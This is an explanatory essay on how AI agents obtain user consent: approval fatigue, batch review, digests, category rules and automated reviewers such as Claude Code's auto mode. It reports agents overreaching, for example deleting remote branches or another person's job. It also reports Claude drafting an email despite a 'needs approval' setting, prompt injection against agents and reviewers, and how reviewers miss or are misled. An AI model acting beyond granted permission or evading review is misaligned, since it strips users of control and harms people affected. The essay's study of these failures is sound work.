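# Batch review, daily digests and permission by category: consent for AI agents that act on a user's behalf

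## What an agent asks for, and what makes a yes honest consent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email account, a calendar, a web browser or a payment card, that it uses to carry out tasks for a person. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) restrict the term to programs that plan and act on their own towards a user's goal, which excludes tools that only complete a line of code as someone types it. An agent can send an email reply itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts one for the user to send.

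Agents of this kind have become ordinary consumer products. OpenAI launched Dots for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to Plus subscribers on 2 December, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, works in the apps its user connects and carries on between conversations. The user can pause it at any time and chooses what it may do alone. How a person should make that choice is a question about consent, and developers have answered it in very different ways.

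A user consents to an action, which is one step in which an agent uses a tool to affect something outside the conversation or to access the user's data. Sending a message is an action, and so is opening a private folder, although opening it changes nothing.

A permission request is a message that stops the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. The model writes out its next step, such as a command to delete a named file. The software around the model holds the command back and shows the user a box with some details and two or three buttons. If the user allows the command, the software runs it and passes the result to the model. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal and has to find another route or give up. Claude Code, a programming agent, works this way by default before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

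Products vary widely in how much they ask. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval, and blocked. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser, where users could set no permissions.

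### Sixty actions in a day

Suppose an assistant manages one person's mail, calendar and shopping. In one day it takes 60 actions: 40 emails filed, 12 calendar changes, 5 messages sent, 2 purchases and 1 permanent deletion.

If the assistant asks every time, the user answers 60 requests. That is one every eight minutes over an eight-hour working day, and at fifteen seconds each they take a quarter of an hour. Other problems are worse than the lost time. Agents tend to work in bursts, so the 40 filing requests would probably arrive in a row, identical except for the sender and folder. During a two-hour meeting, the assistant would stop at the first unanswered request. And because 52 of the 60 requests would concern filing or the calendar, the single deletion request would appear among them, perhaps between the thirty-first and thirty-second emails, with the same layout and button.

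Programmers already have a similar problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes one who found that approving each step defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". OpenAI also complains about lost time, saying that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorization. Sixty prompts a day may be low, since *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions hundreds in a single session.

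Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention as they receive many permission requests, until they approve them without reading. The user is then responsible for actions that nobody examined. Attention declines regardless of what is at risk, so a user may approve a permanent deletion as automatically as the fortieth email.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its requests. A high rate alone doesn't show whether users are tired or the agent mostly proposes sensible things. People's accounts of their own habits give a better hint. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher because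 the answers were self-reported.

Some users stop answering permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that the way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### Stakes and overreach

The deletion deserves more thought than the filing because its stakes are higher. The stakes of an action are how much harm it would do if the user did not want it, whom it would harm, and whether anyone could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly sorts actions by reversibility and impact.

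An agent's actions differ in how easily they can be undone. If it misfiles an email, the user has to search for it. A change to the user's calendar is just as easy to reverse, but the other people at the meeting may already have rearranged their afternoon. Nobody can unsend a message that its recipient has read. The user can usually get a refund for a purchase, with some trouble, but can't recover a permanently deleted file.

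In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 23.4% would never allow deletion. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete an entire C drive, relies on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the setup around it as on the action itself. Deleting a file that a nightly backup has already copied is much less serious than deleting the only copy.

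Harm also comes from overreach, which means acting beyond the task the user gave, even in ways that look helpful. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a program, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Both users had agreed to something, but the agent misjudged how much. OpenAI advises its users against instructions like "Check my email and handle everything" for privacy reasons, but such an instruction also makes consent unclear, because it could be read as permitting nearly all of the 60 actions, perhaps including the deletion.

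### A working test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to what another will do to them, under a certain description of the act. A user who agreed to "tidy the inbox" has therefore not agreed to "destroy the only copy of this contract", even if a single command does both. In medicine, where philosophers have worked out the idea most fully, the patient must also receive the relevant facts, understand them and decide freely, and may usually change their mind.

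Writers on software give similar lists of conditions for consent. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a paper on voice assistants, describes consent as voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on agents that act inside a person's online accounts, argues for authorization that is explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable.

The test below borrows from these ordinary ideas. It is a home-made tool for comparing ways of asking, and no court or standards body uses it in this form. A yes is honest consent when:

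1. the request describes the action accurately;
2. the request states its scope, meaning what the yes covers and for how long;
3. the user can refuse part of it and allow the rest;
4. the user attends to the answer;
5. the user can withdraw the permission later.

A request can reproduce a command accurately and still mislead the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. For example, a message confirming a meeting on Thursday is harmless unless a calendar change that same morning moved the meeting to Friday.

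Traditionally, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a user consents to one action and the consent ends once it is done, whereas a single instruction to an agent can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services. Someone then has to decide which of those actions the original consent covers. Anthropic encountered this problem with its automated reviewer, a second model that checks actions in place of the user. In most of the missed cases the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for instance by treating approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of this one.

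When one request covers several actions, users need a way to refuse only some of them, such as one of 12 calendar changes. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between rejecting a single action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, if a user rejects a purchase, the assistant may propose the same item from another shop.

The requirement that the user pay attention is the most contestable of the five, because it concerns the person who answers as well as the design of the request. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that consent is valid once a person has had a fair opportunity to understand, whether or not they used it. On that view, a patient who ignores a clear explanation is responsible for not understanding it. The argument weakens when whoever asks for consent also controls how many explanations the person receives. A designer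 who sends 60 near-identical boxes can foresee that people will skim them, which is presumably why "unburdensome" is on the voice-assistant list.

Withdrawal can fail for technical reasons. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found that users could not revoke its access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions began without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user reopened it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when several agents share a task, a revocation may not reach all of them, and that outside recipients may already have stored the data. Even a withdrawal that works stops only later actions and does not recall the five messages already sent.

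The test covers only the user's consent. The people who receive those messages, or whose afternoon the calendar change disrupts, haven't agreed to anything. Also, not every action has to meet all five conditions fully. Doctors need more robust consent as risk rises. A patient who silently holds out an arm for a routine blood test has generally done enough, while surgery requires a formal process. Similarly, a glance from the user may be enough for the filing, but the deletion should meet all five conditions fully.

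### When the user decides

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They found that the developers oversaw agents at four points: they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Ways of asking for consent also differ most clearly in timing.

| Arrangement | When the user decides | The 60 actions |
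|---|---|---|
| Asking every time | At each action | 60 separate requests |
| Batch review | Over a group of actions, in one sitting | The assistant collects proposed actions into one list or a few, and the user decides on them together or item by item |
| Daily digest | After the fact | The assistant acts, then reports in the evening; the user reverses what is still reversible |
| Permission by category | In advance | Standing rules: for example, allow filing, ask about purchases, never delete |
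| Automated reviewer | Only when the reviewer passes an action on | A second model allows most actions, blocks some and may refer others to the user |

Real products combine these approaches. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Ortiz describes ChatGPT's Wallet feature, where purchases still go through with the user's approval.

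If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the user's refusal comes too late to prevent it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this exchange "notification rather than control". A user who decides early, however, may not foresee everything the decision will cover. For example, a rule set on Monday may cover a deletion on Friday that the user never imagined.

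Supporters of the different arrangements disagree on four points. First, those who favour batches expect people to answer a few requests more carefully than many. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also says that frequent or hurried requests can degrade review, but this does not show that people read a list of 60 items carefully. Second, standing rules depend on people's willingness to decide before they know the details, and in an earlier study that Salerno and colleagues cite, participants who could set such rules chose "ask" for most of them. Third, supporters disagree about what an honest request or report has to show, since a summary short enough to read may omit a fact that would have changed the answer. Fourth, they disagree about whether permission given early, or notice sent late, is consent at all.

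## Asking before every action, or letting a second model decide

Batch review, daily digests and permission by category have two simpler alternatives, both with serious defenders. The agent can ask the user every time, or an automated reviewer can make most of the decisions. When Anthropic first explained how Claude Code's reviewer worked, Claude Code asked users for permission by default, but since August 2026 most new sessions have started with the reviewer instead.

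### The case for asking the user

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the fullest defence of keeping people in the decision. Its central question is how to judge whether an agent's action matches what its user wants. Users can't list every permission before a task starts, because new steps turn up as the agent works, so somebody has to judge actions along the way. Wang and colleagues give five reasons why models can't do that without the user.

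An automated reviewer compares an action with what the user typed, but people type imprecise instructions. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change. Someone who types "read the file and follow its instructions" has unintentionally authorized any instructions a stranger put in it.

Careful wording would help there, but some of the missing information is known only to the user. The same request can have different right answers for different people, and an action that serves the task may be one the user would object to but never thought to rule out. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on vague programming tasks in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74%. The agents were asking about the goal rather than for permission, but the result suggests that users know things agents need and can't work out alone.

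Attackers can also fool models. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read. If hidden text can take over the agent, similar text may take over the model that checks its actions. Wang and colleagues add that models trained specifically as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data.

Their fourth reason is that people can state their intent directly. If a user allows an agent to read one folder, ordinary software can check every file against that rule and get the same answer each time. A model deciding whether reading a system file is "relevant" to repairing a website must guess the user's circumstances and tolerance for risk.

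Finally, they cite as evidence what companies had built by April 2026. Of 21 agent products, 16 let users limit which folders, services or networks the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. They found no product that used a model to check each action against the user's original request, although five research papers had proposed doing so.

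These counts support less than they seem to. One product can appear in all three groups, and limits and policies are usually decisions made in advance. Counting products that have an approval box doesn't show how often the box appears or whether anyone reads it. The last reason also quickly became outdated, because Anthropic released its reviewer in March and OpenAI released one in April. Claude Code, one of the products in the count, now uses such a reviewer by default.

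So the argument shows that the user needs a say somewhere. It supports asking every time only if users also know most when the actual action is in front of them, which is often true. A person who sees "permanently delete contract_final.pdf" may remember that it is the only signed copy. A reviewer cannot find that out if the user never mentioned it.

Wang and colleagues say that current permission requests turn users into "OK-button machines". They want fewer and better requests, and cite browser warnings about insecure websites, which most people ignored until researchers simplified the wording and made the warnings less frequent. They would let models filter out clearly safe actions and draft rules for users to edit, but users would keep the final say.

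They also answer the objection that better models will soon make the user unnecessary, arguing that no reviewer, however capable, can supply information that nobody gave it. But a capable reviewer could detect that something is missing and ask the user. If reviewers did this reliably, much of the disagreement would disappear, because both sides would ask the user about roughly the same actions.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

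Anthropic calls its automated reviewer "auto mode". Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, sets out the order in which the software checks an action:

1. The software applies any rules the user has set to allow, ask about or deny that kind of action. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything bypass the reviewer.
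2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with exceptions for protected files and for the first read elsewhere, which needs the user's answer.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most commands to the operating system and requests to the internet.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of written instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The software also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, since injected instructions arrive that way. This partly addresses Wang and colleagues' worry about attacks on the judge, but it leaves the reviewer with less context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell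 whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

In the version Anthropic first described, the reviewer makes up to two passes. The first is a quick yes or no, tuned to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reasons about the action before making a final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overreach. The first pass alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. With both passes, the reviewer stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the overreach, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases. It also comes from a reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

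By default the reviewer blocks many actions, including running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data outside the project, mass-deleting data in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent install software that the project already lists as required, and delete jobs that the agent created earlier in the session.

A user can clear many of these blocks by approving the action in conversation, but the message has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague, because a force push overwrites the shared history of a program and the user hasn't said which branch. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent thinks the reason for it has passed.

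Some denials are hard, meaning the user can't override them by approving the action in conversation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own hard denials.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route. The user gets a notification and can approve the action for another try. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change either threshold.

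### How the reviewer became the default

Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, which was out by 28 September, made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*).

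The latest change also affects people who aren't programmers. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. In Claude Code, people who had already chosen another default kept it, and sessions at organizations set up for American health-privacy rules still start in manual mode.

OpenAI's equivalent for its programming agent, Codex, appeared in late April 2026. It was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it in early June. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can change only certain files and has limited network access. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as a setting that has a second agent, instead of the user, review certain requests to go outside the sandbox.

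OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of the agent's commands and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts itself. This gives it more context than Anthropic's reviewer, but also exposes it to more text that an attacker might have written. The software interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn. The user can approve a single retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

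### The case for the reviewer

Supporters of automated review compare it with what people do when software keeps asking for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex users who turn off all the restrictions, write rules so broad that they permit almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off. For those users, even a reviewer that misses some dangerous actions is an improvement.

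The reviewer also interrupts the user far less often than manual approval would. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and manual approval would have stopped it for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the seven cases, so only three needed the user. The 99% approval rate doesn't show that the approvals were right, but the same reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

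Another argument for a second model is that it separates reviewing actions from carrying them out. Developers train the main agent to finish tasks, so it may come to treat a permission request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and its developers can test and improve it on that alone. It also checks the fortieth action as carefully as the first.

Anthropic says its reviewer matched or beat manual approval on every measure it tried, including a study of 1,053 paid testers that a later section examines. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is useful because the work was real, but a model graded the harm, and people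 chose their own mode, so those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Resistance to prompt injection is harder to credit to the reviewer, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

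Neither company recommends relying completely on its reviewer. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer offers no protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

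### Products at the two extremes

Michael and Roesner looked for something between these positions. Besides the five commercial agents, they examined 21 published proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. The proposals pursued three aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. Each aim appeared in at least eleven proposals, but no proposal fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

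The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to hand the decision to a model that users could barely inspect or control. In Codex, for instance, automated review applied to every tool in a session or to none, so a user couldn't have it for web requests and still review email actions themselves.

Their most troubling case involved the Claude chatbot. They had set a permission to "Needs approval", which most people would take to mean that Claude would ask first. Claude created an email draft without asking, and the software had marked the action in the technical log as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only ways they found to prevent this were to block the tool or remove its access.

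An unsent draft does little harm, but the label misstated who was deciding. Michael and Roesner say that such products create the "appearance" of control while reducing actual control. Their sample covers two companies over a few weeks, and the products have changed since. Michael and Roesner share Wang and colleagues' concern for user control, but they want safety to depend more on rules that software can enforce, not on people answering more requests.

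### What consent remains

When an automated reviewer allows an action, the user is not asked about that action. Any consent has to come from the user's instruction or choice of mode.

A user's instruction can be enough to show consent. If a user writes "permanently delete the three duplicate invoices in my Downloads folder", asking again adds little. Anthropic's rules for reading approvals are strict in this respect, and a sentence that names the action and its danger is better evidence of consent than a click on the fortieth identical confirmation box. In such a case, the reviewer checks whether the user has already consented.

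A second model is less reliable when the user's instruction is vague. Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, a much harder test than Anthropic's own. A reviewer that allows an action in such cases is guessing what the user would have said. Even a correct guess is only a prediction of consent, and the user may reasonably object to not being asked.

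Many unwanted actions aren't dangerous. If the assistant with 60 actions a day had a reviewer with rules like Anthropic's, the reviewer would probably allow the filing and block the permanent deletion unless the user had named the file. But it might also allow a polite message accepting a dinner invitation the user meant to decline. The message wouldn't destroy or leak anything, and rules written to prevent damage to computer systems give little guidance about a person's social life.

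Users keep some power to refuse or withdraw consent. They can state limits in conversation, although Claude Code may lose a limit when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold. Users can also return to manual mode at any time.

Someone who reads about auto mode, understands roughly what it blocks and switches it on has agreed to a way of making decisions, much as a manager does when delegating to a deputy. That agreement is weaker when auto mode is the default. Claude Code shows a notice linking to the documentation only once, at the top of the first terminal session that starts in auto mode by default, and people who skim permission requests may well skim the notice too.

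## Batch review: one decision over a group of actions

With batch review, the user still makes the decisions, but in a few sittings. An assistant that takes 60 actions a day might then interrupt its user only a handful of times.

People use the word "batching" for three arrangements, which differ in how much the agent has already done when the user looks.

A queue holds actions that the agent has prepared but not yet taken. For example, twelve calendar changes might wait in a list until lunchtime, each with its names and times. If the user refuses a change, the agent doesn't make it.

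A user usually approves a plan before the agent has worked out the details. The user might agree to "clear the inbox, move next week's meetings to the afternoon and order printer ink". A plan like this is quick to read, and the agent can then work without stopping. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one step. In this example, the agent could order the wrong ink because the plan doesn't include the cartridge number.

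At a checkpoint, the agent pauses so the user can review the steps it has already taken, and refusing a step means undoing it.

Some systems combine these arrangements. Devin, a programming agent, prompts its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code separately, according to Wang and colleagues. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that works in a web browser, also starts with a plan. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), it then groups the agent's actions under each step, with summaries that the user can expand.

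Most products that ask for approval do so one command at a time. Batch review is much rarer. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons, and their only example of bundling related operations into one decision is a research system, IsolateGPT.

### Building the queue

A designer first has to decide which actions belong together. If a list contains only similar items, such as 40 emails to file, the user makes the same kind of judgement each time and can spot an odd one more easily. A mixed list is harder to scan, but it can keep related actions side by side. For example, a batch might include a message confirming Thursday's meeting and a calendar change moving that meeting to Friday. Each looks fine in a list of its own type, so the user is more likely to notice the conflict if the software groups actions by errand. Good grouping only partly solves the problem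 of harm that builds up over several steps, which a later section covers.

The designer also has to choose between one button for the whole list and a separate answer for each item. One button is faster, but it doesn't let the user refuse part of the group, and honest consent requires that option. A common compromise in other software is to tick every item in advance and let the user untick some, though a user who does nothing still approves everything. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action's details before approving it, so the user could correct the cartridge number without rejecting the order.

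Refusing one item in a batch can make another approved action harmful. Suppose the assistant proposes to cancel one hotel booking and make another. If it cancels the old booking as soon as the user approves that line, and the user then refuses the new hotel, the user has nowhere to stay. *Metis* (2026) describes a control layer for programming agents that settles every open question in a batch before it carries out the first approved action. Under that rule, a user who finds the new hotel too expensive can still go back and keep the old booking.

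That rule covers only the actions already in the batch, and the agent may come up with others after a refusal. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, saw the agent carry on with a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. In a queue, the user might not see the replacement until the next review, and by then may have forgotten the refusal that led to it.

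### What the agent does while it waits

An agent is not much use if it stops completely until the user's next review. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, lets it keep working. When an action needs approval, the software saves the exact action and its details and gives the agent a reference number. The agent can then work on something else or tell the user what is pending. Once the user approves, the software runs the saved version, so the details can't change between the request and the action.

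Batch review works best when the assistant's other tasks don't depend on the user's answer. If the assistant is waiting for approval to move a meeting, it can safely keep filing email, but it shouldn't start inviting people to the new time.

The software also has to handle requests that nobody answers. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, compares the options for the program that surrounds an agent's model. The program can refuse automatically after a time limit, which keeps work moving but makes the decision for the user. It can also wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Joshi noted the choice for five programs, without recording their versions, and four of them waited with no time limit.

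When several requests are open, the software must also match each answer to the right request. If it tracks only one "current request", a click can approve something the user never saw. Joshi recommends giving every request its own identifier and withdrawing all open requests when the user stops the agent, so that a late click on "allow" does nothing. He leaves open whether requests should survive a restart. In one of his cases, the program cancelled a pending request as it shut down, and the software recorded the cancellation as a refusal by the user.

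### When an approval goes stale

A snapshot preserves the action, but circumstances can change before the user approves it. By lunchtime, a purchase may no longer be available at the price the assistant saw at nine, or somebody else may have taken a proposed meeting slot.

Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls an approval stale when the facts that justified it have changed before the action takes effect. In Peng's main example, a team can spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to transfer 1 credit and waits for a manager's approval. While it waits, a second agent transfers 1 credit from a different account. The manager then approves the first transfer, which was within the budget when the agent requested it, and the team's spending reaches 11.

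Peng compares three remedies:

- The software can recheck the budget when the approval arrives. This prevents overspending, but the manager may approve a transfer and then see the software reject it.
- It can hold back any other transfer from the same budget until the manager answers.
- It can reserve the credit for the pending transfer and refuse competing requests immediately.

In a small test, one transfer waited for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer arrived. All 16 unrelated transfers went through, whether the software used rechecking, a hold or a reservation. With rechecking, the competing transfer took the last credit and the approval was wasted. The software refused the competing transfer after about a second with a hold, and immediately with a reservation.

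Protecting approvals slowed unrelated work when the system was busy. In a larger test with 64 teams, 18% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval delay under rechecking, compared with 12.4% under reservations and 7.5% under holds. But rechecking lost every pending approval, while the other two lost none. The tests used scripted database workloads designed to produce conflicts, without language models, so they don't show how often approvals go stale in practice.

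A personal assistant can reserve some things, such as a calendar slot it marks as tentative, but usually not a price. Before acting on an earlier approval, it should therefore compare the current price, slot or email thread with what the user saw, and ask again if something important has changed.

How long an approval lasts depends on the action. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies self-adjusting systems in which a language model gives approvals, and estimates how long each approval remains valid. By analogy, permission to file a newsletter could last for weeks, but permission to buy a plane ticket might last only minutes.

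### How batch size changes the odds

Suppose each action has a 99% chance of being what the user wants, and errors are independent. A batch of 10 then contains at least one error about 10% of the time, because 1 − 0.99^10 is 0.096. A batch of 50 contains one about 40% of the time. If the chance for each action is 90% instead, a batch of 10 contains an error about 65% of the time.

Fifty actions at 99% accuracy produce half an error on average, whether the user reviews them in one list or in 50 requests. Batching changes how many good items surround each bad one and how many actions a single careless click approves.

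Batch size also matters when a careful user can only approve or refuse the whole batch. Over 50 actions, a user who notices every error and refuses any batch containing one would block an average of about 19 good actions if all 50 arrive in one batch, but only about 4 if they arrive in five batches of 10. Either way, the user stops an average of half an error. A user who knows that a refusal will hold up so much good work has a reason to let a doubtful item pass, so large batches need item-by-item answers.

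An assistant's errors are often related. If it misunderstands which folder is for invoices, it may misfile all eight invoices that day. For the same overall accuracy, related errors leave more batches error-free, but the other batches contain several mistakes, and the user is more likely to notice a pattern.

### A model of when to check

The same tradeoff applies to checkpoints. Checking after every step wastes the user's time, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake may have ruined every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

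They began by watching eight people use three agents for tasks such as booking travel, editing an image and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, they tended to follow the same cycle:

1. Confirm: the user looks at the current result and decides whether it is right.
2. Diagnose: if it's wrong, the user goes back to the last point known to be right and inspects each step until the first error.
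3. Correct: the user tells the agent what went wrong.
4. Redo: the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The model puts a time on each part of this cycle. Suppose a task has N steps, and the user has verified everything up to step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task correctly is, in slightly condensed notation:

T(i, j) = c(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × ( D(i, m) + k(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1) )

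The sum Σ runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, since any of them could be the first to go wrong.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(i, j) | Expected time from step i to the end of the task, if the next check is after step j |
| c(j) | Time the user needs to confirm the result after step j |
| P(i, j) | Chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, found by multiplying their success rates |
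| V(j) | Expected time from step j to the end with the best choice of later checks; it is 0 after the final check |
| F(i, m) | Chance that the first error is at step m: every step before it succeeds and step m fails |
| D(i, m) | Time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m and find the error |
| k(m) | Time to explain the correction to the agent |
| R(m, j) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
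| V(m − 1) | Best expected time from the last correct step, where the model resumes after an error |

The user always spends time on the check. If everything is right, the only time left to count is from step j onwards. If something is wrong, the user also spends time finding, explaining and redoing it, then continues from the last correct step. The computer works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the best next check from each step.

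Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out k(m) because the user has to explain every error no matter when the check happens.

If the user has verified step 4, only step 5 remains. The final check takes 1 unit, and there is a 15% chance of spending 2 more on inspecting and redoing the step before returning to the same position. The expected total is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), or about 1.5 units. From step 3, checking after each of the two remaining steps takes about 3.1 units on average, while waiting until step 5 takes about 2.4, so it is better to skip the check after step 4.

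Zhou and colleagues report a full schedule with checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Solving their equation by hand from the start with these numbers gives checks only after steps 2 and 5. In both schedules, the less reliable early steps get a check sooner than the later ones.

The schedule of checks depends heavily on the accuracy of each step. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the model checked after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. It checked much less often above 80%, and only at the end at 99%. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

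### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times.

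The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most of the benefit came from early mistakes, for which checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for mistakes in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

People spent more time on confirmation in total, but each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. When they checked only at the end, some felt lost, and one participant said, "I don't know which step to check." This suggests that smaller groups of actions are easier to review, although the study measured speed and preference rather than how many mistakes people missed.

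The design of the main comparison favored checkpoints because every pair of tasks contained an error. The accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues used imply that about a third of such tasks would go perfectly, and in those, extra checks would only add time. The study also didn't include a group that approved every step, so it can't show that checkpoints beat asking every time.

The model also assumes that one mistake makes every later step wrong. That is reasonable for a recipe, where the wrong ingredient spoils the soup, but less so for filing email. If the assistant misfiles the third of 40 emails, the 37 after it may be fine. The user can fix that one email without redoing the rest, so there is less reason to check early.

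### Actions that nobody can redo

The model measures every mistake in time, including the time needed to redo a step. That makes sense for an item in a shopping cart, but not for the permanent deletion of the only copy of a contract. The term V(m − 1) assumes that the agent can return to the last correct state, which no longer exists after the deletion.

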